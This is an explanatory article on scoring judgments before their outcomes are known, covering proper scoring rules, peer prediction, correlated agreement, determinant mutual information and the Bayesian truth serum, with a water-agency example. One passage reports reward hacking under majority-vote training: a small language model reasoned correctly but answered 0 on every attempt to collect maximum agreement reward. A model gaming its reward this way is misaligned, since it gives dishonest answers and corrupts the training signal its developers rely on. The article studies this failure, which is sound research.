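# Scoring judgments before their outcomes are known: peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum, reciprocal scoring and intermediate questions

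## When a judgment has to be scored before its outcome

Scoring a judgment normally means waiting for its outcome. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, a formula scores the forecast once the day's weather is known. For about twenty years, economists and computer scientists have worked on cases where the outcome will be known too late to be useful or will never be known, a problem they call *information elicitation without verification*. The available methods compare what a person states with a substitute for the truth, usually other people's statements but sometimes a later panel's verdict or an event that happens sooner. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods that use other people's statements. Many have been proved to reward honesty under stated assumptions, but Lehmann advises against using them in science,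 policy or business for now because the evidence that they work on real people is sparse and weak.

Suppose a water agency asks an AI system for a plan to keep a city supplied through dry years. The agency hires ten reviewers to judge whether the plan is sound, meaning that the city will get through the next six years without rationing if the agency adopts it. Each reviewer is a judge, and the judge's stated answer, either a probability or a plain "sound" or "unsound", is a report, which may differ from what the judge believes. The outcome is the fact that would settle the question, here whether the city rations water. The agency has to decide this month but won't learn the outcome for six years.

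### Three kinds of question

The only difficulty with scoring answers to the agency's question is the wait, because anyone will be able to check in year six whether the city rationed water. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, includes among its target cases outcomes that lie "too far in the future to provide effective incentives to current raters". Lehmann adds a worse case, in which the outcome eliminates the reward. An adviser whose fee is due next quarter, and who must estimate the chance that the client goes bankrupt before then, does best to answer zero, because the client will pay the fee only if it survives. The reviewers of the water agency's plan have the same incentive if the plan's failure would bankrupt the agency.

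No future event will settle some other questions about the same plan, such as whether it strikes a reasonable balance between the cost of new reservoirs and the risk of taps running dry. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) addresses judgments like this, for which no public criterion of truthfulness exists. Some factual reports can't be checked either, because only the person reporting can observe the fact. Lehmann's example is whether a participant in a drug trial drank alcohol during it.

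Other questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as how many days of rationing the plan will prevent compared with the agency's existing policy. The city will follow only one of the two policies, so nobody will observe the outcome of the other. Subtracting two ordinary forecasts, one in case the agency adopts the plan and one in case it does not, fails to isolate the plan's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths given a mandate. Likewise, the agency may be most likely to adopt the plan when the reservoirs are already low. Karger and colleagues instead ask for a baseline forecast and a second forecast that assumes immediate adoption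 with all else equal. Comparing these forecasts does address the policy's effect, but the answer still can't be checked.

The reviewers' answers can also turn a question that would have resolved late into one that never resolves. If their reports persuade the agency to reject the plan, no one will observe what its result would have been after six years. An agency that scores only forecasts about the plans it adopted will therefore never check the pessimistic forecasts that led it to reject others.

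### Proper scoring rules

When the outcome does become known, the standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which judges expect their best score if they report the probability they actually believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. Both of the usual formulas are penalties, so lower scores are better.

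The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a reviewer who believes that the plan has a 0.7 chance of success:

- Reporting 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

If the reviewer believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The reviewer controls only the first term, which is zero when r equals p, so reporting p minimizes the expected penalty.

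The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the judge gave to whatever in fact happened. For the same reviewer:

- Reporting 0.7, the expected penalty is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61.
- Reporting 0.9, it is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76.

The Brier and log rules diverge when reports are close to 0 or 1. A reviewer who reports 0.99 for a plan that fails gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log penalty of 4.6. If the reviewer reports 1, the log penalty is infinite, which makes the log rule an awkward basis for payment.

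A simple scoring rule can fail to be proper. If the agency penalized reviewers by the absolute difference between p and y, the reviewer who believes 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. Counting right and wrong calls is a milder failure. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, since it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls on, and 0.51 earns the same score as 0.99.

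### What six years do to a payment

Suppose the agency pays each reviewer $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty). A reviewer who has not opened the plan and puts its chances at 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25. A day's study would move that belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and in both cases the expected penalty falls to 0.16, so the study is worth $90. If the reviewer gives up $60 from other work that day, a bonus due tomorrow is enough to make the study worthwhile.

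If the bonus is paid six years later, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year reduces the value of $90 to about $51. An even chance that the agency drops the scheme or loses track of the reviewer reduces it to about $25. The reviewer then skips the study and reports 0.5, which is an honest estimate without it.

So delay mainly reduces diligence. Lehmann points out that honesty remains the best policy when a proper score is multiplied by a constant, including the probability that anyone will ever compute it. But the expected loss from dishonesty shrinks. Shading a report from 0.7 to 0.9 costs our reviewer an expected $40 if payment is prompt and about $11 under the six-year scheme, and staying on good terms with the plan's vendor could easily be worth more than $11.

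Paying reviewers more can make their effort worthwhile, but it doesn't produce the scores any sooner. Miller and colleagues prove for peer-based scores that a large enough multiple of the payment makes any amount of effort worthwhile, provided the other judges also make the effort and report honestly. In the example, the agency would have to offer about $2,360 per point instead of $1,000, which it may well be able to afford. Over thirty years, discounting alone would multiply the payment by seventeen. Even if the agency can pay enough, in year six it will be too late for it to learn which of the ten reviewers deserved attention this month.

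### Signals, priors and equilibria

To pay reviewers now, we have to score each report against something that already exists, and the most readily available comparison is the other nine reports.

A *signal* is a judge's private evidence about the question. One reviewer has rebuilt the plan's rainfall model and found it optimistic, and another has watched a similar plan succeed elsewhere. The *common prior* is the assumption that all ten reviewers started from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals. The worked example of Miller and colleagues fits this case well. Before reading the plan, every reviewer gives it a 0.5 chance of being sound. A reviewer gets a favourable signal 85 per cent of the time if the plan is sound and 45 per cent of the time if it is unsound. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer with a favourable signal should put the probability that a given colleague also has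 one at 0.71, and a reviewer with an unfavourable signal should still put it at 0.54.

Real judges rarely start from one prior. Lehmann notes that public data from forecasting studies often show respondents with very different ones.

Suppose the agency now pays $100 to any reviewer whose verdict matches that of a colleague drawn at random. This payment does not produce a *truthful equilibrium*, in which no judge gains by lying so long as the others tell the truth. Even if all nine colleagues are honest, the reviewer with the unfavourable signal expects $54 for saying "sound" and $46 for the honest answer. But the payment does produce an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which all judges give reports unrelated to their evidence and none gains by changing alone. If everyone says "sound" without opening the plan, each reviewer collects $100, and anyone who alone gave a different verdict would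 collect nothing.

Better payment rules can make truth-telling an equilibrium, but they do not make it the only one. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) explains that peer prediction has stayed out of practical use partly because the organiser must know the prior and partly because other equilibria may pay as much as truth-telling or more. The main drawback of scoring judges against their peers instead of the outcome is that each judge needs some confidence in the others. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge who simply wants the highest expected payment should be honest whatever the others do. Lehmann therefore recommends scoring against the truth wherever it is available.

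### Three uses of a score

The agency might want a score to make its reviewers honest and diligent, to find out which of them are good, or to train the AI system that wrote the plan. One good score may not serve all three purposes, though people often speak as if it would.

A judge's honesty and diligence depend on the score they expect. Even a very noisy score can encourage both, as long as truthfulness and effort raise it on average.

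Ranking judges depends on the scores they actually receive, not on their expected scores. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) illustrates this with students who earn grades for grading one another: an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F is not the same as a B. The paper defines *measurement integrity* as the property that a judge's reward measures the quality of that judge's reports. In simulations and on real peer-grading data, the published peer-prediction methods mostly lacked this property compared with simple baselines. The methods that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of the graders improved some methods on both counts, so the trade-off may be avoidable, but a proof that a score rewards honesty does not show that it can also identify the best reviewer.

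Waghmare and Ziegel note that even when outcomes are known, different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose four plans all succeed. One reviewer gave each plan a 0.5 probability of success, while another gave three of them 0.99 and the fourth 0.02. The second reviewer has a slightly lower average Brier penalty than the first (0.24 against 0.25) but a much higher average log penalty (0.99 against 0.69).

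Ranking judges can also make them less honest. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that prizes for the top few places on public forecasting sites give entrants a reason to distort their probabilities, because a bold report has a better chance of coming first than an accurate one. Judges who can choose their questions can also improve their scores by avoiding uncertain ones. To protect an average Brier score of 0.16, a judge should skip every question whose true probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even when they know that probability exactly, because answering would be expected to worsen the average. A prize for the best of the agency's ten reviewers would also have given each of them a reason to keep useful evidence from the rest.

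A score is tested hardest when it is used to train an AI system. Ten people would have to guess, or arrange, that everyone will say "sound", but training can produce that kind of agreement without any arrangement, because each update strengthens whatever earned reward. The clearest examples come from *majority-vote* training, in which a language model answers the same problem many times and earns reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two science problems answered by Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, late in such training. In each, the model's reasoning reached the correct result (68.4 grams of sucrose in one, a formula for a wheel's top speed in the other), but the model then gave 0 as its final answer. Every attempt agreed on 0, so a single model had reached the uninformative equilibrium and earned the maximum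 reward.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that collapse happens because a change that pushes all answers the same way is rewarded on every problem at once, while a change that helps with one problem is rewarded only on that problem. Collapse therefore gets worse as the training set grows. The paper cites a finding that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and that models consistently gamed the reward on 512 or more. A score that is good enough for paying ten reviewers once may therefore be a bad target for thousands of training updates. Agreement can still be useful for training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that majority-vote training can improve a model before it collapses. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which analyses when such votes can replace verification, says it is still unsettled when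 training without labels works.

### What stands in for the outcome

The main methods replace the missing result with different things, so what the agency would have to provide depends on the method.

| Method | What replaces the outcome | What the organiser must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Another reviewer's report | At least three reviewers; an estimate of the common prior and of how signals shift it |
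| Bayesian truth serum | The distribution of answers that the reviewers predict, set against the actual one | Two questions per reviewer, a fixed list of answers and, in the original version, a large pool of reviewers |
| Reciprocal scoring | The median forecast of another panel | Two independent panels of forecasters with strong track records |
| Later judgment | The verdict of a better-informed panel, say in year two | Funds for that panel, and a promise to convene it that reviewers believe |
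| Intermediate questions | Events in the coming months that bear on the result | Questions that resolve soon and whose answers ought to shift the six-year forecast |

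## Peer prediction: paying a report for how well it predicts another report

Paying one reviewer to match a second fails when the first has an unusual signal and expects the second to disagree. Miller and colleagues instead treat the first reviewer's report as a forecast of the second's, and grade that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The first reviewer can honestly report a bad impression while expecting the second to report a good one, because the forecast already allows for that disagreement.

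### The method step by step

1. The organiser writes down the prior probability that the plan is sound, and how often a reviewer would get a favourable signal if it were sound and if it were not.
2. Each reviewer reads the plan and reports "favourable" or "unfavourable". Nobody has to state a probability.
3. The organiser picks another reviewer as the peer and uses Bayes' rule to turn the first reviewer's report into a probability that the peer will say "favourable".
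4. When the peer's report arrives, the organiser scores that probability with a strictly proper rule and pays the first reviewer accordingly.

Suppose the water agency's plan is sound with probability 0.5. A reviewer gets a favourable signal with probability 0.8 if the plan is sound and 0.3 if it is not, so the overall probability of a favourable signal is 0.55. A favourable signal raises the probability that the plan is sound to 0.40/0.55 = 0.727. The probability that the peer also gets a favourable signal is then 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. An unfavourable signal lowers the probability that the plan is sound to 0.10/0.45 = 0.222, and the peer's probability of a favourable signal to 0.411.

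The organiser pays the log score without its minus sign, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better. If the peer is honest, a reviewer with a favourable signal expects:

- for the truth, 0.664 × ln 0.664 + 0.336 × ln 0.336 = −0.639;
- for a lie, 0.664 × ln 0.411 + 0.336 × ln 0.589 = −0.768.

After an unfavourable signal, an honest report scores −0.677 on average and a lie scores −0.810. Honesty scores higher than lying after either signal, and the average honest score across both is 0.55 × (−0.639) + 0.45 × (−0.677) = −0.656.

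To prove this in general, let g(t | s) be the probability that the peer has signal t when the reviewer has signal s. A reviewer who has seen s and reports a expects a score of Σ g(t | s) ln g(t | a), summing over the peer's possible signals. Reporting s instead raises the expected score by Σ g(t | s) ln [g(t | s) / g(t | a)], which is never negative and is zero only if s and a imply the same forecast of the peer's signal. Miller and colleagues call the requirement that different signals imply different forecasts *stochastic relevance*, and prove that it fails only by numerical coincidence. The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule.

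In this example, paying reviewers simply for matching would also make honesty an equilibrium, since a reviewer with either signal expects the peer to have the same one. The scoring rule becomes necessary when good signals are common. In the paper's own example, 85 per cent of signals are good for a good product and 45 per cent for a bad one, so a rater with a bad signal still expects the peer's signal to be good. Under the scoring rule, though, the rater's expected score is −0.69 for reporting honestly and −0.76 for lying (the paper gives −0.75 because it rounds the probabilities first).

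The organiser can then multiply the scores to pay for effort and add a constant so that nobody owes money. Suppose reading the plan costs a reviewer $60 of other work. An honest reviewer who reads it scores −0.656 on average, while one who doesn't can do no better than answer "favourable" and expect −0.716. The gap is 0.060, so reading pays once a point is worth a little over $1,000. At $1,100 a point plus a flat $1,200, a reviewer who reads the plan and reports honestly on an honest panel expects $478, or $418 after the cost of reading, compared with $413 for a reviewer who guesses.

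### The better-paid panel that reads nothing

All of this assumes that the peer is honest. Suppose instead that all ten reviewers say "favourable" without opening the plan. The organiser turns each report into a forecast of 0.664 that the peer will say "favourable". The peer always does, so each reviewer scores ln 0.664 = −0.410 and is paid $749. That score is better than the honest average of −0.656. A reviewer who alone said "unfavourable" would score ln 0.411 = −0.889, so no one has a reason to deviate. If all ten always said "unfavourable", each would score −0.530, which is also better than the honest average.

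This happens because the organiser's probabilities in step 1 describe honest reviewers. The organiser keeps applying them when the reports no longer depend on anyone's evidence, and so still scores a lazy panel's favourable reports as forecasts that came true.

Tuning the payments more carefully won't fix this in the smallest case, with two judges, one question and two possible answers. There, any payment rule that uses only the reported signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites Jurca and Faltings's 2005 proof of this result. A scheme meant to encourage honesty could therefore teach people to lie when they would otherwise have told the truth.

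Miller and colleagues offer a partial answer. The organiser can charge each reviewer the score of some other reviewer, so that all payments sum to zero and the panel cannot raise its total pay by colluding. But a panel that reads nothing then breaks even before costs, as an honest panel does, and saves $60 per reviewer. So I expect balanced payments to remove the extra pay for laziness, but reviewers would still be tempted to skip the reading.

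Shnayder and colleagues describe the experimental literature as divided on whether people actually find the better-paid equilibrium. They consider the evidence that uninformed answers are a problem compelling, but also cite a 2014 study in which such answers did not seem to be one. That study offered participants many possible answers, which makes it harder to converge on one without talking. The agency's reviewers have only two, and "favourable" is the obvious choice.

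### Subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway

The fix is to ask several questions and compare how often reviewers agree on the same question with how often they agree across different ones. A panel that always says "favourable" agrees just as often across different plans as it does on a single plan, so its agreement carries no information about any of them. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) turned this comparison into a payment rule for questions with two answers, the first multi-task mechanism.

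Say the agency has plans from three districts, and two reviewers each read all three. After the reports come in, the organiser randomly chooses one plan as the bonus question. The reviewers get a point if they agree on it. The organiser then compares one reviewer's report on a second plan with the other's report on the third, and deducts a point if they match. Neither reviewer knows in advance how each plan will be used.

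With the probabilities above, two honest reviewers of the same plan both say "favourable" with probability 0.365 and both say "unfavourable" with probability 0.265, so they agree with probability 0.630. On different plans they agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Their expected payment is the difference, 0.630 − 0.505 = 0.125. Reviewers who always give the same answer get 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who say "favourable" at random nine times in ten also get 0, because they agree with probability 0.82 whether the plans are the same or different.

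One lazy reviewer facing an honest one also expects zero. The expected score depends on what Shnayder and colleagues call the Delta matrix, which gives the probability of each pair of signals on the same plan minus its probability on different plans. Here the entries are 0.0625 for each matching pair and −0.0625 for each mismatched pair. Every row and column sums to zero, so if one reviewer ignores the signal, the expected score is the sum of a positive and a negative entry that cancel. If both reviewers are honest, it is the sum of the two positive entries, and no other pair of strategies can do better.

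Reviewers who all swap the two labels, saying "unfavourable" whenever they mean "favourable", earn as much as if they had all reported truthfully. Shnayder and colleagues think this unlikely to matter in practice because swapping takes coordination and gains nothing. More seriously, an uninformative equilibrium survives. If everyone else skips the reading, a reviewer who does it still earns zero, the same as the others. The repair is an improvement because reviewers now earn less when they all skip the reading than when they all do it and report truthfully, but it cannot make effort worthwhile for a reviewer who expects none from the others.

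### When there are more than two answers

Suppose reviewers can call a plan sound, fixable or unsound, and two honest reviewers of the same plan report each pair of verdicts with these probabilities:

| | Peer: sound | Peer: fixable | Peer: unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| **Fixable** | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| **Unsound** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Honest reviewers give the same report with probability 0.58 on the same plan and 0.34 on different plans, so their payment is 0.24. If they instead agree to say "sound" whenever they think "fixable", the probabilities rise to 0.82 and 0.52 and the payment rises to 0.30, although the agency loses a distinction it wanted.

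The problem is that a reviewer who thinks a plan is sound is more likely than usual to have a peer who thinks it is fixable. Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this kind of overlap is, using 325,523 assessments that students at a large provider of online courses had made of one another's work on 104 questions. Plain agreement was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

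Their *correlated agreement* mechanism counts two answers as matching whenever the pair occurs more often on the same question than across questions. "Sound" and "fixable" match because the pair occurs with probability 0.12 on the same question and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 across questions. Honest reviewers therefore earn 0.82 − 0.52 = 0.30 without merging any answers. The proof is the same as for two answers. Honest reviewers collect every positive entry of the Delta matrix and no negative ones, and uninformed answers earn zero.

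Merging "sound" with "fixable" still earns 0.30, the same as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues call this weaker guarantee *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no strategy earns more than honesty and every strategy that ignores the evidence earns less. Honesty earns strictly more than all other strategies, leaving aside some relabelling strategies, only if no two answers have the same pattern of matches. This was true of roughly half of the course questions. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that for some sets of probabilities, no payment of this general form can make honesty the unique best choice, even if the organiser knows every probability exactly.

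The organiser must know which pairs of answers go together. Otherwise, they can estimate this from the reports, using half of the questions to set the matches for the other half. The guarantee then becomes approximate, and the number of questions needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and with the inverse square of the error allowed.

### Paying for mutual information

The proofs for these payments are all easier to follow in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. It is zero when the two are independent. It also satisfies the *data-processing inequality*, which means that if a reviewer garbles a signal before reporting it, by lying, guessing or merging categories, the report cannot carry more information about the peer's report than the signal did.

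Kong and Schoenebeck turned that rule into a general method. According to *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), the method pays each participant the mutual information between their report and a peer's. Lying garbles what the participant knows, so it can't raise the payment. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh's approach of rewarding both agreement and variety amounts to paying one measure of mutual information.

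The recipe also helps explain the flaw in the original method. A forecaster who knew only that 55 per cent of reports are favourable would score −0.688 on average, while honest reviewers score −0.656. The difference, 0.032, is the mutual information between two honest reports (in natural-log units). Reports from a panel that always says "favourable" have zero mutual information, but if the organiser subtracts the base-rate score from the payments using the assumed 55 per cent, the panel still gets ln 0.664 − ln 0.55 = 0.188. To pay for real information, the organiser has to measure how often each report actually occurs, which takes more than one question.

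Measuring it raises a problem of its own. The usual formula, Shannon's, contains a logarithm, and *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of questions can yield an unbiased estimate of it. A payment that is wrong on average might reward a lie. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, got around this with a different measure, the absolute value of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For our two honest reviewers it is

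0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185 × 0.185 = 0.0625.

If the reports are independent of each other, the determinant is zero. Suppose that one reviewer wants to please the plan's vendor and says "favourable" after half of all unfavourable signals. The new table is the old one multiplied by a matrix that describes this habit:

| Signal | Says "favourable" | Says "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1 | 0 |
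| Unfavourable | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. This matrix has determinant 0.5, so the measure falls from 0.0625 to 0.03125. Garbling cannot raise the measure, because the determinant of a table of reporting probabilities never exceeds 1 in absolute value. It reaches 1 only when the reporter is honest or relabels the answers.

To turn this into a payment, Kong splits the questions into two groups. For each group, the organiser counts how often each pair of answers occurred and takes the determinant of the matrix of counts. The payment is the product of the two determinants. Its expected value is proportional to the square of the measure above, so the average payment is never negative, even when two reviewers have opposite tastes. Each group needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, so the method needs at least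 four questions in total for two possible answers and six for three.

The resulting guarantee is stronger than correlated agreement's. Honesty maximizes a reviewer's expected payment *whatever* the others do, and it beats everything except relabelling if at least one informative peer is honest. The organiser needs no prior and no knowledge of which answers go together. (Chen, Zhu and colleagues have since used a determinant-based score of this kind with language models, in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025).)

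Four questions are enough for the proof, though I doubt anyone would want to be paid this way. With two reviewers and four plans, the payment is +1 about 4 per cent of the time, −1 about 3 per cent of the time and zero otherwise, and it averages 1/64 for honest reviewers. For the average payment to exceed $240 for four days of reading, a point would have to be worth more than $15,360, and an honest reviewer would sometimes owe that much. Adding up payments over nine peers lowers the required value of a point to about $1,700, and more plans would lower it further.

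Kong also proves that the score can rank judges. With at least three informative judges, differences in expected score are proportional to differences in how closely each judge's reports track the truth. This result assumes that the judges' signals are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, which the honesty guarantee does not require.

### What the proofs assume

| Payment | What the organiser must know | Questions needed | Main assumptions about judges |
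|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | The prior and the probability of each signal | One | They share the organiser's prior; their signals are independent given the truth; the peer is honest |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That matching signals go together | At least three similar ones, with two answers each | They cannot tell bonus questions from the rest |
| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of answers go together | At least three similar ones | As for Dasgupta and Ghosh |
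| Kong | Nothing about the signals | Twice the number of possible answers, all similar | They follow one strategy on every question and do not communicate |

All four also assume that judges care about the payment and not about what happens as a result of their reports.

"Similar" questions here must be indistinguishable before judges look at them, and the signals on one question must be independent of those on the others. Under this assumption, the judges no longer need a common prior. Kong lets reviewers hold different beliefs about how signals are distributed, as long as they all accept that the questions are similar.

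Assuming that a judge uses the same strategy for every question is easier to justify for some payments than for others. For payments based on agreement, Shnayder and colleagues show that if judges get the questions in random order, varying the strategy earns the same on average as using a blend of those strategies throughout. Kong's payment multiplies determinants together, so this argument no longer applies and the proof has to assume a constant strategy. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines the wider class of strategies in which a judge looks at all the signals before choosing any answers.

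### A single strategic decision

The agency has one plan to decide on this month, and the multi-task payments need several.

It could split the plan into parts and ask separately whether the rainfall model, the demand forecast and the budget are sound. But these questions are not alike, and a reviewer might find nearly all budgets inadequate and nearly all rainfall models acceptable. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) drops the requirement that questions be identical. It still requires signals on different questions to be independent, but the parts of one plan tend to be sound or unsound together. If the rainfall model is too optimistic, for example, the budget probably is too.

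Pooling the plan with 29 others from other cities looks more promising to me, but it makes the assumption that judges treat all questions alike less plausible. Reviewers can tell the plans apart, so one could report honestly on 29 of them and call the thirtieth "favourable" regardless, because a friend wrote it. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, that reviewer would lose only about a thirtieth of the expected payment. Visible differences between plans also let reviewers agree by basing their reports on something irrelevant, such as a plan's length.

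The original method works with one question but needs the prior. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings, which is reasonable for films or restaurants, but they acknowledge that a new kind of proposal has no such history and that reviewers may start from different beliefs. Suppose that the organiser uses a prior of 0.5, but one reviewer began with a 0.9 probability that the plan is sound and then got an unfavourable signal. This reviewer still thinks that the peer's report will be favourable with probability 0.66, which is almost exactly the forecast that the organiser would attach to a favourable report. The reviewer's expected score is therefore −0.641 for falsely reporting a favourable signal and −0.767 for reporting truthfully. With these signals, any reviewer who started above about 0.76 does better by reporting an unfavourable signal as favourable.

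Miller and colleagues' remedy is to ask reviewers for their prior beliefs before showing them the plan. This might work if the reviewers have heard nothing about the plan, but strategic plans are often debated in public long before anyone reviews them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who apply peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, consider the shared prior the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

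Reviewers may also know things about one another. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a mixed panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the organiser asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may distort it so that it better predicts the others' reports. Miller and colleagues compare this with an earlier economic model of "Yes Men", employees who tell the boss what they expect the boss to think.

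Independence given the truth seems to me the least likely assumption to hold. All ten reviewers read the same document and probably rely on the same rainfall records. In the extreme case, one shared model gives all of them the same signal, right or wrong. If the agency had several plans to compare, honest reviewers would then agree 100 per cent of the time on the same plan and 50.5 per cent across plans. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment would be 0.495, about four times what independent reviewers earn, even though the panel would know no more than a single reviewer. The honesty guarantee would still hold, because it covers only whether judges report their signals truthfully, not whether those signals are correct.

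Finally, people usually care how a strategic decision turns out. In the worked example, a reviewer who hides an unfavourable signal to please the vendor loses only 0.133 points, or $146 at $1,100 a point. Miller and colleagues would raise the payments until they outweigh a reviewer's interest in the outcome, which is possible if the organiser can put an upper limit on its size.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modification of the original method that works with a single question and makes honesty pay strictly more than any other equilibrium, including the one in which the panel is lazy. It requires full knowledge of the common prior, and Shnayder and colleagues add that it needs reports from a large number of judges. An agency that faces one unusual decision therefore still needs to know the prior, whichever payment rule of this type it chooses.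 *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the alternative to asking many similar questions is to get the missing probabilities from the judges themselves, by having each of them predict what the others will say.

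## The Bayesian truth serum: asking for an answer and a prediction of others' answers

If judges predict one another's answers, the organiser no longer needs to know the prior. Prelec used this idea in the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It rewards answers that are *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than the judges collectively predicted. It works with one question, so the water agency could use it on its single plan.

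### The procedure and the score

1. Each reviewer picks an answer from a fixed list, here "sound" or "unsound".
2. Each reviewer also predicts what share of the panel will pick each answer.
3. Once all the reports are in, the organiser compares the actual shares with the predicted ones and gives each reviewer this score:

score = ln(fₖ / mₖ) + α Σⱼ fⱼ ln(qⱼ / fⱼ)

- k is the answer that this reviewer gave, and j runs over all the answers on the list.
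- fₖ is the share of the panel that gave answer k.
- mₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that reviewers predicted for k (the nth root of the product of n predictions).
- qⱼ is the share that this reviewer predicted for answer j.
- α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

Suppose 60 per cent of a large panel say "sound", and the panel's mean prediction of that share was 45 per cent. Everyone who said "sound" gets an *information score*, the first part of the formula, of ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29. If the mean prediction for "unsound" was 55 per cent, everyone who said "unsound" gets ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32.

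The second part, the *prediction score*, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A reviewer who predicted an even split gets 0.6 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.02. If that reviewer said "sound" and α is 1, the total is 0.27.

The prediction score applies an ordinary logarithmic scoring rule to a reviewer's prediction of the panel's answers, so it can be computed as soon as the panel has answered. But only the information score depends on the reviewer's own answer, so the prediction score gives reviewers no reason to reveal their own signals, as *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* points out.

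### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

People tend to think that their own opinions are widely shared. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but the inference can be sensible, because your own opinion is evidence about what other people think.

The reviewers in the peer prediction example get favourable signals from 80 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones. A reviewer with a favourable signal expects 66 per cent of the panel to have one too. Colleagues with unfavourable signals will predict only 41 per cent, so this reviewer expects the panel's mean prediction to be lower than the actual share of favourable signals. Likewise, a reviewer with an unfavourable signal expects the panel's mean prediction for unfavourable signals to be lower than their actual share.

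On a large and honest panel, the information scores are:

| The plan is | Actual share "favourable" | Mean prediction | Score for "favourable" | Score for "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| Unsound | 0.30 | 0.47 | −0.46 | 0.34 |

After a favourable signal, a reviewer assigns a probability of 0.727 to the plan being sound, and so expects a score of 0.08 for answering truthfully and −0.37 for lying. After an unfavourable signal, the reviewer expects 0.12 for answering truthfully and −0.29 for lying.

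To see why this works in general, suppose that the other judges are honest and that signals are independent once the truth is fixed. Bayes' rule then turns the information score for answer k into the average, over all colleagues, of

ln [P(truth | colleague's signal and k) / P(truth | colleague's signal)].

This is how much a colleague's log probability of the truth would rise on learning that you had signal k. For example, if the plan is sound and your signal is favourable, learning your signal would raise a colleague's probability that the plan is sound from 0.727 to 0.877 if their own signal was favourable, and from 0.222 to 0.432 if it was unfavourable. These two groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the panel, and averaging the logs of the ratios of new to old probability with those weights gives 0.28, as in the table. A false answer would move colleagues to the wrong probabilities, which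 the log rule penalizes on average.

If α is 1, the total score is the log of the probability the reviewer gives to the truth, plus a term that is the same for everyone. When the plan is sound, reviewers with favourable signals score 0.24 and those with unfavourable signals score −0.95. The gap of 1.19 equals ln(0.727/0.222). In theory, then, the agency can rank its reviewers this month exactly as a log score would once the truth was known. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, call this a bonus property of the serum, since the score reflects expertise as well as honesty.

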